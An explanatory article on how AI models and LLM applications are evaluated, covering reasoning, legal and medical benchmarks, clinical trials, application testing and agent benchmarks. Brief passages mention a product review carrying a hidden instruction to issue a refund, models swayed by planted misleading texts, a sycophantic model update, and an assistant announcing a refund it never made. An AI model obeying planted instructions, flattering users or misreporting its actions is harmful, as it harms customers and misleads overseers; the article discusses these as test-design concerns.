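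All these comparisons are rough. Each benchmark paper counts once, however many questions it has or teams use it, and so does each message, whether it asks for a recipe or a merger agreement. Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, and OpenAI warns that its newer figures, for September 2026, probably understate business and technical use for the same reason. The ChatGPT shares in the table are also at least a year older than the benchmark counts.

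The choice of tests should also reflect how much damage mistakes do, not only how often each use occurs. Suppose a firm expects 900 requests for emails and 100 questions about contracts each week, and a wrong answer about a contract does 50 times as much damage as a bad email. If the error rates are equal, the expected damage from contracts compared with emails is 5,000 (100 × 50) to 900, so most of the testing should go to contracts.

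OpenAI chose the fields for GDPval, a 2025 benchmark, by economic value. Professionals wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. This gives weight to work that is valuable but rare in chat logs. It also leaves out much consumer use of ChatGPT, since 73% of messages sent on consumer accounts in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work.

### What counts as correct reasoning

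Reasoning is a good example of how a test's design limits what it can measure, because researchers test it so often. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2024. Reasoning was the most common subject, with 18.5% of the benchmarks, ahead of alignment (8.1%) and code generation (5.7%).

A tester can judge reasoning by the final answer, by the steps or by a proof that a computer checks. Judging by the final answer is by far the most common method. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% at least partly used exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with the answer key.

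A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. The same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. Exact matching marks the first answer correct, and only a second question or a look at the steps would expose the method. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on deriving and extending results in theoretical physics, makes the same objection to tests that rely on numerical agreement alone.

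Checking the steps requires a reader who can follow them. Human experts assessed the proofs for First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems in mathematics. Experts are expensive, so testers often use a language model as the reader, but they then have to test that model too.

### Forty-nine out of fifty in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) grades only final answers. Its 50 unpublished problems were collected from physicists in areas from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tools for running code and searching the web, solved 49 of the 50 for under $3 each on average. Without web search, it solved 46.

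As recently as February 2025, models could not solve most of the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025). Chandra and colleagues used different problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they judged their collection to be more advanced on average than other existing ones.

At first, several more of Astra's answers counted as wrong because they didn't match the answer key. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. At this level, a disagreement is evidence against the key as well as the model. Testers should also recheck some of the answers that agree with the key, because the model and the key can agree by making the same error, as can happen in differential testing.

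Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each version of the test. Even if the 50 problems are representative, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%.

Software had to be able to check the answers, which affected both the choice of problems and their wording. One physicist asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The natural answer is a formula, but the same formula can be written in many ways, and the researchers feared that a language model would make mistakes when comparing them. So they supplied values for the quantities involved and asked for two numbers. That makes grading easy, although a model could get both numbers right with a formula that fails for other values.

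Every problem also needed a known but unpublished answer that was hard to guess. This excluded important open questions and much of what physicists do before they calculate anything, such as building a theory or deciding which question is worth asking. Suitable problems are easier to find in some areas of physics than in others, and the collection has seven from quantum field theory but only two from particle physics.

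With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. It was also the problem that the researchers found hard to convert into a numerical answer, and its intended solution depends on reading some terms in the question loosely. The failure may be due as much to the question as to the model.

### Proofs that a computer checks

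Mathematicians and models can write proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms and assumptions used. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, so Lean is suitable for problems that no human has solved. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem and the "dying percolation conjecture" among the open problems that AI agents solved in 2026. The first is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the second is about random networks at the point where an infinite connected cluster is about to form. OpenAI released a formal proof with its Navier–Stokes solution, and the percolation proof is in Lean.

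The program checks the theorem as written, which may differ from the theorem people had in mind. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers. So a person still has to read the definitions and the statement, though not the whole proof. This is usually far less work, since the proof of a one-page statement may take thousands of pages.

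A solved conjecture shows that a model can solve at least one problem of that difficulty, perhaps with help. To get a score that estimates how often a model succeeds, testers have to choose the problems beforehand and report the failures too.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) has such a list, with 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. It selects problems whose proposed solutions are comparatively easy to check, so the available oracle again influenced what was tested. Problems that call for a new concept or a better explanation are hard to include in any of these formats, and high scores on other problems are weak evidence of how well a model would handle them.

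### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

Bean and colleagues call this question construct validity. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that many developers have used to test reasoning. To solve one, a model must understand the text, work out which calculation to do and then do it correctly. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as "12 − 5", and having the scoring program evaluate it, so that an arithmetic mistake isn't counted as a failure of reasoning.

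The choice of questions can also make a test narrower than its name suggests. The AIME, the American math competition that Ai2 used to test Olmo, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles large numbers.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured it. Just 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample covers benchmarks up to 2024, before the rapid growth in tests of agents, and excludes journals in specialist fields such as law.

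Testers can look for one kind of invalid score by removing the questions from a multiple-choice test and seeing how often the model still answers correctly. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on three legal sections of MMLU, the collection of exam questions mentioned earlier. The model averaged 87.3% with the questions and 65.4% when it saw only the four possible answers, where guessing at random would give 25%. On three medical sections, it got 52.2% without the questions.

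The wrong options may have been easy to recognize, for example because the right one was worded more carefully. The training data may also have included the questions, since MMLU is widely copied. In either case, part of the 87.3% came from something other than applying the law.

### From one field to another

The gaps in education or law would matter less if scores in one field predicted scores in another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared their rankings. Models that ranked high on one reasoning benchmark tended to rank high on the others, and about equally high on knowledge benchmarks. So whether a benchmark was labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge" made little difference to which models did well.

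Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks on which a language model judged free answers formed a separate group. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias tests. A developer who reports BBQ accuracy as evidence of fairness may mostly be reporting how well the model reasons.

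These results are less encouraging for prediction than they look, because the models ranged from tiny to very large. Larger models tend to be better at most things, which alone would make the rankings similar. The results are much less useful for choosing between two strong models. Similar rankings also don't show how well a model will score in another field. If three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 60, 50 and 40 in law, the ranking is the same, but each model scores 30 points lower in law.

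Molfetta and colleagues compared law and medicine directly. Their legal test has 1,127 questions about pairs of European Union acts, for instance on whether one act repealed the other or extended it. Seven models answered these questions and a set of medical exam questions under three conditions: without a source, with a helpful text, and with a text that the researchers had altered to suggest a wrong answer. In a misleading legal text, the date on which a rule took effect might be different. The instructions allowed the models to disregard a text that seemed unreliable. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

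| Model | Law: no source | Law: helpful | Law: misleading | Medicine: no source | Medicine: helpful | Medicine: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
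| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

Without a source, every model did worse in law than in medicine, by 14 to 27 points. But the order of the models was almost the same, which Spearman's rank correlation can express as a number:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two tests. ρ is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. Only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B swapped places, so the sum of d² is 1 + 1 = 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/336 ≈ 0.96.

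Adding a misleading text changed the models' ranking far more than changing the field did. The correlation between the legal questions without a source and the same questions with a misleading one is about ρ = −0.68. Resistance to misleading texts also did not carry over from law to medicine (ρ ≈ −0.64). The comparisons cover only seven models, all from 2024 and 2025, and six scored within seven points of each other on the misleading legal texts, so the exact values mean little. Still, the good agreement in the first comparison clearly did not hold when misleading texts were added.

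Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially prone to trusting false authority in law. Their figures support this for the two gpt-oss models and, by a smaller margin, for Gemini. The other four models did worse with misleading texts in medicine than in law. To show how accuracy falls as more of the text becomes misleading, the researchers graph results for gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models with the largest gap between the fields.

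Helpful texts improved results much more in law than in medicine because a language model had written the legal questions from those same texts. The medical texts were background passages that another model had generated.

A law firm could learn more from its own small test than from any of these rankings. It could give each candidate model a few dozen questions with statutes that are no longer in force, and count how often the model flags the statutes as outdated.

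## Medicine: from exam questions to trials

Healthcare accounts for about an eighth of new benchmark papers, but a benchmark seldom involves a real patient. Researchers test medical models at roughly five levels, each closer to everyday care than the one before. The table shows how the same man, who has a blood clot in his lung after a long flight, might appear at each level:

| Level | What the model gets | What the level adds |
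|---|---|---|
| Exam question | All the important facts and a choice of answers, one of them "pulmonary embolism" | A basic check of medical knowledge |
| Realistic written case | His own account of being short of breath, and the question of what to do | An open answer that has to suit this patient |
| Patient record | Notes, test results and old letters, many of them irrelevant | Finding what matters in untidy documents |
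| Simulated consultation | "Short of breath since yesterday", and nothing more until it asks | Choosing questions and tests, and deciding when to stop |
| Trial | Whatever the man or his doctor types | What people do with the answers, and sometimes how patients fare |

### Exam questions

Exams are the easiest level of testing to run because answers can be marked against a key. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) assembled 30 public medical benchmarks and tested 61 models. The models averaged 78.4% on MedQA, which consists of questions like those in medical licensing exams, and about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of much harder specialist questions. These averages include some very small models, and the strongest models tested were from late 2025, so today's best models probably do better on both.

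Models that do well on exam questions don't always give good open-ended answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on tasks with a checkable answer but eighth of 12 on open-ended tasks, where language models judged the answers. One judge was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which may have favored the style of related models, and OpenAI's models took the first two places. But on many tasks the second judge was a Google model, so bias is a less likely explanation for Gemini's lower rank.

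Some models, especially small ones, also favoured certain positions in the list of options. A tester can check for this by asking each question again with the options in a different order.

### Realistic written cases

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collected 2,756 cases from four online medical communities, in English and Chinese, each with a reply from a verified doctor. Software turned the replies into 16,702 yes-or-no criteria, about six per case, with weights from −10 to 10. A language model then decided which criteria each answer met:

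$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the criteria met}}{\text{total weight of the positive criteria}}$$

Negative scores count as 0. For the man with the blood clot, the criteria might be +10 for sending him to hospital at once, +5 for naming a clot as the likely cause and −8 for recommending antibiotics. An answer that sends him to hospital at once but recommends antibiotics and doesn't name a clot gets (10 − 8)/15 ≈ 0.13.

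The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. Models lose points for leaving out anything important that the doctor mentioned, so the score is not the percentage of answers that were right. A second doctor who answered the same questions might also score well below 100%. The most common error, accounting for 35% to 48% of failures, was not adapting medical knowledge to the particular patient, as when a model recommends a standard drug to someone whose kidneys cannot tolerate it.

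Of the 38 models, 84% did worse on cases newer than their training data. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign of contamination. But they also found that giving the models relevant medical information recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the models lacked recent knowledge. The cause matters to a hospital because contamination would mean that the scores on older cases are too high, whereas a search tool can partly make up for outdated knowledge.

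A model can also name the right disease but be poor at differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases a patient might have. Doctors need that list so they don't overlook a dangerous one. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues that found this pattern. Rao's team combined accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning into one score, the area of a five-sided figure. If the full figure has an area of 1, the score is the average of the products of neighbouring values. A model with 0.8 in every area gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A model with 0.9 in four areas and 0.4 in differential diagnosis gets (3 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.36)/5 = 0.63. The scores are almost equal even though the second model is much worse at differential diagnosis, so a reader needs all five values.

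### Patient records

Results from tests on medical records are hard to check because the records are confidential. Warner and colleagues point out that MedHELM, a broad suite of medical tests published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, relies so heavily on restricted data that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MR-Bench, from hospital data. They report that even advanced models show a "pronounced gap" between exam scores and accuracy on clinical decisions.

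A study in *Science* in April 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, tested an OpenAI model on several kinds of task, including real emergency cases. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), they graded its diagnoses at three moments between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors across the experiments. M3 Global Research, a market research company, says that the model was o1-preview and that the emergency cases came from the charts of 76 patients.

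The two findings are compatible, because Ren and colleagues compared models' performance on real records with their exam scores, while the Boston researchers compared a model with doctors, who may also find real records harder than exams. But the sample of 76 patients is small. If a model diagnoses 80% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way.

### Simulated consultations

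A patient record already contains what doctors and nurses thought worth asking and testing. In a simulated consultation, the model has to choose the questions and tests itself. The best-known current example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft presented in *Science* and in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its orchestrator program has the AI play a panel of medical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first chooses what to ask about the patient's history and physical examination. It then orders tests, and more if the results show they are needed, revising its possible diagnoses as it goes.

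Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on SDBench, a benchmark in which another language model holds the case file and reveals findings only on request. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

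The lead was therefore smaller on typical cases, at 33 points instead of 47. The physicians were generalists working alone. They would normally refer a very unusual case to a specialist, but Microsoft did not test specialist teams. The physicians also could not see or examine patients, which probably put them at a further disadvantage. The journal's hard cases are public, so the scores on cases newer than the model's training data deserve the most weight.

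SDBench also estimates the cost of the tests ordered, because a system could otherwise raise its accuracy by ordering every test. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 81% of the hard cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. Because this was a simulation, the results don't show how much a hospital would actually save or whether patients would recover sooner.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. The study will add real patients, but comparing assessments still doesn't measure whether the system improves patients' health.

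### Trials with people

In a randomised trial, participants are randomly assigned to have the model's help or not, so the groups should otherwise be similar. The most relevant trial for consumer chatbots is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by a team under Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier. The team gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some participants could consult one of three language models from 2024, and the others could use any source they liked.

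When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the group that did not use them. Users often left out important details and did not always adopt correct suggestions. The scenarios were fictional and the models are old, but neither fact explains why the same models did so much better on their own.

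Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well on its own. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked on written cases, some of them with access to GPT-4. The two groups had nearly the same median scores (76% with GPT-4 and 74% without), while GPT-4 alone scored clearly higher than both. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will help its doctors therefore has to test how doctors perform with it.

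### How old the tested models are

Trials are rare, and many concern old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) is an analysis of 11,628 records on language models in medicine, dated January 2023 to June 2026, from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Over that period, the number of records per quarter grew from 52 to 2,346.

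Only 296 records (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues call "trial-grade". Even this figure overstates the number of trials, because 208 of the 296 were observational studies and only 84 were randomised trials.

To measure how far research trails behind the technology, they define an evaluation lag:

$$\lambda = q - \max_{f} r_f(q)$$

Here q is the quarter in which a study appeared. For each model family f that the study names, r_f(q) is the quarter of the family's latest release by then, and "max" is the most recent of these quarters. For example, one trial in the collection appeared in the second quarter of 2026 and named GPT-4. The family's latest release was GPT-4.1, from the second quarter of 2025, so λ = 4 quarters.

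This rule gives the study the benefit of the doubt. If the researchers had used the original GPT-4 from early 2023, the lag would be 13 quarters.

Among the 5,775 records that named a model that could be dated, the average lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about 18 months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

### The comparison with a fixed mix of models

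Some of this increase would have happened even if researchers had not changed their habits. Suppose half of all studies test family A, which never gets another release, and half test family B, which gets one every quarter. Each quarter, the lag for A grows by one quarter and the lag for B stays the same, so the average lag grows by half a quarter. If researchers gradually switch from A to B, the average grows more slowly.

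Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this calculation with the real mix of families from 2023. With that mix held constant, the average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers offset by moving to newer families is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 0.56$$

or about 56%, with a margin of error from 50% to 65%. At 100% the lag would have stayed constant, and at 0% researchers would have offset none of the ageing. So medical researchers do switch to newer models, but too slowly to keep up.

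### Why randomised trials tested older models

The table compares four types of publication with other empirical studies. A family is current if it had a release in 2024 or later, and discontinued otherwise.

| Type of publication | Difference in lag, in quarters | Difference among current families only | Tested a discontinued family | Stated the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | +4.62 | +0.02 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
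| Reviews | +3.51 | +0.09 | 64.8% | 36.9% |
| Comparisons of models | −1.12 | −0.28 | 24.9% | 83.4% |
| Preprints (not yet peer-reviewed) | −1.13 | −0.09 | 15.6% | 77.3% |

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag because of the models researchers choose, which would be easier to change than the length of a trial. They reject the explanation that trials lag because they take years to approve, run and publish, since the difference disappears among studies of current model families.

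But a slow trial can end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. Suppose researchers chose ChatGPT in early 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and published in 2026. Their trial would count as a test of a discontinued family, so the comparison among current families would leave it out. If they had chosen GPT-4 in 2023 instead, the rule would date their model to 2025 and hide most of the delay. The comparison also includes only 22 trials, and its margin of error is about half a quarter in either direction.

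The start dates of the trials would help show whether the researchers chose models that were already old or whether the models were new at the start and became old because the trials were slow. Trial registries often record these dates.

The 62% is probably too high as well, because the search rules classify the word "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. A trial from June 2026 that calls its model only "ChatGPT" in the title and abstract gets a lag of 13 quarters, even if it used the newest version. The list of releases also ends in 2025 and marks the Kimi family as discontinued since 2023, although Kimi K2.6 was one of the models in the contamination audits described earlier. Such errors make studies look more outdated than they are, but dating every GPT-4 study to the latest GPT-4 release makes those studies look less outdated, so the net effect on the average lag is unclear.

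### Missing versions and untested agents

Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model, only half stated the version or something equivalent, such as the date of access. However, Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked for model names and versions only in titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version in the full text. Papers that compare several models have more reason to put exact names in the abstract, which could partly explain their much higher figure.

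The conclusion that half of the randomised evidence "cannot be attributed to a determinate model version" therefore goes too far. Someone could check the 29 trials without a stated version by spending a few days at most reading them. CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of AI, already requires trials to report the model version, so journals could ask for it before accepting a paper.

Agentic systems were the fastest-growing topic, with 678 records. Seven of these (1.0%) were trial-grade, compared with 2.5% for all topics. Part of this gap exists because the field is new. The number of agentic records grew by about 50% per quarter, and at that rate roughly four-fifths of them come from the last four quarters, too recently for many trials to have finished. The small number of trial-grade records is still a reason for caution, because an agent that orders a test or changes a prescription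 can do harm before anyone reads its answer.

PubMed covers computer science conferences only partially, so it lacks many technical papers on agents and benchmarks. These are mostly not trials, so including them would lower the 2.5% share of trials. PubMed also depends on indexers to label a study's design, and they can miss trials, which makes the share too low.

### Trials in which the model can change

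Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose that researchers either name the newest available model when they register a trial and adapt if a better one appears, or treat the model as replaceable from the start. The trial would then test a way of working, such as showing a doctor the model's list of diagnoses before the first blood test. Its result could remain useful after the original model is no longer available.

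The weakness of this design is that it averages the result over several models. If one model helps and another does harm, the average may show no effect. A trial that needs 400 patients to detect the overall benefit needs about 1,600 to detect an equally large difference between the benefits of two models, each used for half of the patients.

A newer model may also be worse, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was. Before each replacement, the researchers should therefore test the new model on the same written cases and records as the old one, with a pass mark set in advance. They should also assign patients at random to care with or without a model throughout the trial. If all the patients treated without a model came from the first year, a change in staff or a bad flu season could look like an effect of the new model.

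A conventional trial of one fixed version is simpler and easier to interpret when a product's model rarely changes, or when the use is high-risk and every version needs its own approval. The replaceable design is better suited to general assistants, whose developers may release several versions before a trial ends. In either case, researchers should record the exact model version used for each patient so that others can analyse the results for each version separately.

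## Testing the whole application

In the trial of medical chatbots described above, the models named a relevant condition far more often on their own than when a person typed the questions. The user is one of several parts that surround a finished model, and a fault in any of them can spoil the result. An online shop's assistant that looks up the returns policy and issues refunds can have all of these parts:

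| Part | Its job in the refund assistant | How it can make a good model fail |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model to refund only what the policy allows | It still gives the old limit of 14 days |
| Retrieved documents | A search program adds relevant passages from the policy | It finds the policy for another country |
| Tools | One looks up orders, another pays out money | The order tool returns a date that the model misreads |
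| Memory | Keeps facts from earlier conversations | The model repeats an exception that staff made only once |
| Filters | Block harmful requests and answers | They block a complaint about a kitchen knife |
| Other models | A second model reviews refunds above £100 | It approves whatever the first one recommends |
| User | Describes the problem | The customer has two orders and doesn't say which one |

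A benchmark of questions about refund rules would reveal none of these faults, because it gives the model the right rule and the right facts.

### Which older methods still work

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into three layers. The shell is ordinary code, such as tools and interfaces. The orchestration layer assembles the prompt from the user's words, instructions, documents and history. The inference core is the model and the software that runs it.

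Many faults involve more than one of these layers. Suppose the shop's database stores the delivery date 3 April 2026 as 03/04/2026, and on 20 April the customer asks for a refund under a 30-day policy. The model reads the date as 4 March, counts 47 days instead of 17 and refuses the refund. The database returned the right date and the model subtracted correctly, so both would pass if tested separately.

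Ma and colleagues name four differences from traditional software. Many different outputs can be right, and an answer depends on the conversation so far and on stored state. Some abilities emerge from training, so nobody can verify them by reading code. Finally, an application combines several subsystems that can fail in new ways together. (Ordinary software also has stored state and interacting subsystems, so some of these are differences of degree.)

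They go on to list six challenges and propose four strategies. "Retain" means keeping the method that already works best and supplementing it. "Translate" means adapting an old idea to language, for instance by checking whether an answer has the right meaning instead of the exact expected words. "Integrate" combines methods from software testing and AI research, and "runtime" continues the testing after release. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the refund assistant:

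| Challenge | Example | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Judging meaning and consistency | "We've sent back £40" and "Your £40 refund is on its way" are both right | Translate |
| Unlimited possible inputs | A request full of slang arrives on day 30 | Integrate |
| Changing state that is hard to observe | One customer's details appear in another's conversation | Runtime |
| Abilities that change between versions | A new model calculates better but gives in to pressure more often | Translate |
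| Security and ethics | A product review contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund | Retain |
| Several media and subsystems | The model misreads a photo of a damaged parcel, and later steps rely on it | Integrate |

The assignments are loose. For the last challenge, Ma and colleagues also recommend keeping ordinary load tests, which measure how the system performs with many users. Their paper is conceptual and does not test whether the strategies find more faults than other approaches do.

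Ma and colleagues also propose a message format, AICL, in which every message between agents carries an identifier, a time, the model version and its context. Such records would make faults like the misread date much easier to trace. They say that past runs can be "replayed exactly", but this can only be true of the recorded messages. If a tester asks the model again, the answer may differ, for example because the load on the server has changed.

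### Four choices in a test case

Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, present a scheme for designing individual tests, which Dobslaw and colleagues expanded in 2026. A tester has to choose four things:

- **The software under test**, which includes the component, the model and the settings. Replacing the model or editing the prompt creates a new system that needs testing again.
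- **The goal**, broken down into properties that a test can check. "Safe refunds" might become "never pays more than the purchase price" and "never pays twice".
- **The oracle**, which decides whether each property holds.
- **The inputs**, including deliberate variations in wording and format.

The main new idea is the distinction between atomic and aggregated oracles. An atomic oracle judges a single output, and an aggregated oracle combines many judgements, which can come from repeated runs, variants of the prompt or settings, or several judges. An aggregated oracle needs a rule for turning these judgements into a verdict. A strict rule fails the system after one violation, while a threshold rule might require 90% of the runs to pass. A tester can also report the whole distribution, including the worst results.

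Dobslaw and colleagues recommend the strict rule, under which every run must pass, for safety and security, but a small number of runs will probably miss a rare failure. If an assistant pays twice in 1% of conversations, there is about a 90% chance that ten runs will all pass (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one double payment.

The number of inputs also grows quickly. In one example, a model sorts software users' reports into four classes, and the tester wants at least 50 reports per class, or 200 in total. Each report gets three harmless variants, such as a changed line break, which adds 600. A fifth of the reports also get two rewordings that bring them close to another class, which adds 80. The total is 880 inputs, and running each ten times takes 8,800 runs.

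Dobslaw and colleagues examined six open-source testing tools, including DeepEval, Promptfoo and Giskard. All six can apply fixed checks and use a language model as a judge. None lets the tester set a rule for combining the results of repeated runs of the same input, and none measures whether the inputs cover enough cases. A team can write a short script to combine the results, but measuring coverage is harder because nobody can list everything a customer might type.

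### Three tests for a refund

The following tests check the refund assistant at three levels. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery.

| Level | Set-up | Test | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model alone, with the correct policy in its prompt | Ask about a £40 order that arrived 31 days ago | The model refuses and gives the deadline as the reason |
| Integration | The model, the real policy search and order tool, and a dummy payment tool that only records requests | On 20 April, request a refund for order 1182, which cost £40 and arrived on 3 April | The dummy tool receives exactly one request, for order 1182 and £40 |
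| End-to-end | The complete application in a test shop | A simulated customer forgets the order number, supplies it when asked and later requests the same refund again | The shop's accounts show one refund of £40, and the assistant's last message agrees with them |

The component test is easy to repeat, and a failure points directly to the model or its prompt. This test cannot find the date fault, because the tester has already worked out the number of days. The integration test can reveal the fault because the date has to pass from the database to the model.

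The end-to-end test can reveal that the assistant pays a refund twice when the customer repeats the request. It can also reveal that the assistant announces a refund without making one, so the test has to check the accounts as well as the message. When the assistant fails, the tester may need the other two tests to find out why. Another language model often plays the customer, and it may be more patient and precise than real customers.

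The payment tool needs its own component tests. It should reject any amount above the purchase price and any second payment for the same item, whatever the model requests. Unit tests are enough because the tool is ordinary code, and its limits still hold if someone manipulates the model into breaking the rules.

### Five steps at 98%

To issue a refund, the assistant must find the order, find the policy, make the right decision, pay the right amount and report the result correctly. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, all five succeed in 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of conversations, so about one customer in ten gets a wrong result even though every component scores well.

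Errors are often not independent, since one confusing message can cause several mistakes. This would raise the overall success rate, because the failures would be concentrated in fewer conversations. The rate would range from 90% if failures never coincided to 98% if they always did. The independent case is therefore close to the worst one, provided that the 98% holds in real use. Component tests with tidy inputs may overstate the 98%, in which case the overall success rate can be well below 90%.

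Models score lower on some safety tests when the interactions are longer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts about elections, half of them harmful, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In simulated conversations that imitated influence campaigns step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The length of the conversations may explain the lower scores, but the campaigns may also have been harder to recognize.

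### How many runs it takes to notice a decline

Dobslaw and colleagues ran DroidAgent, an agent that operates Android apps, ten times with each of two older models. Its task was to create a set of flashcards named "Computer Science". It succeeded once with GPT-3.5 and nine times with GPT-4o. Even with such a large difference, comparing one run of each would be misleading fairly often. If the true success rates are 10% and 90%, the better model wins 81% of such comparisons (0.9 × 0.9), the two tie in 18%, and the worse model wins 1%.

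Smaller changes take far more runs to detect. Suppose the refund assistant has long succeeded in 90% of test conversations, and the team wants to know whether a new prompt has lowered this to 80%. It could do ten runs and accept the prompt if at least nine succeed. The team would then reject the prompt 26% of the time if the success rate was still 90%, and accept it 38% of the time if the rate had fallen to 80%.

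With 100 runs, the team can raise an alarm if 84 or fewer succeed. This rule gives a false alarm 4% of the time when the assistant is unchanged, and detects a fall to 80% in 87% of cases. About 80 runs are enough to detect the fall four times out of five with a similar risk of false alarms. If the old success rate is not known, the team needs roughly 160 runs of each version.

These numbers apply to repeated runs of one conversation, or to conversations drawn at random from a larger set. Running a single conversation 100 times gives no information about other conversations. The team can stop after the sixteenth failure, because the alarm is then certain and the remaining runs can't change that.

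### Faults in agent benchmarks

Developers can also compare agents on published benchmarks, which have multiplied since 2024 but have their own faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the agent gets a positive score only if it completed the task.

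A shortcut violates task validity. If the refund policy uses a test case as an example and gives its answer, the agent can copy that answer without applying any rule. An impossible task also violates task validity, since even a perfect agent will fail. A weak grader violates outcome validity. For instance, a grader that looks for the word "refunded" in the last message would accept "I have not refunded your order".

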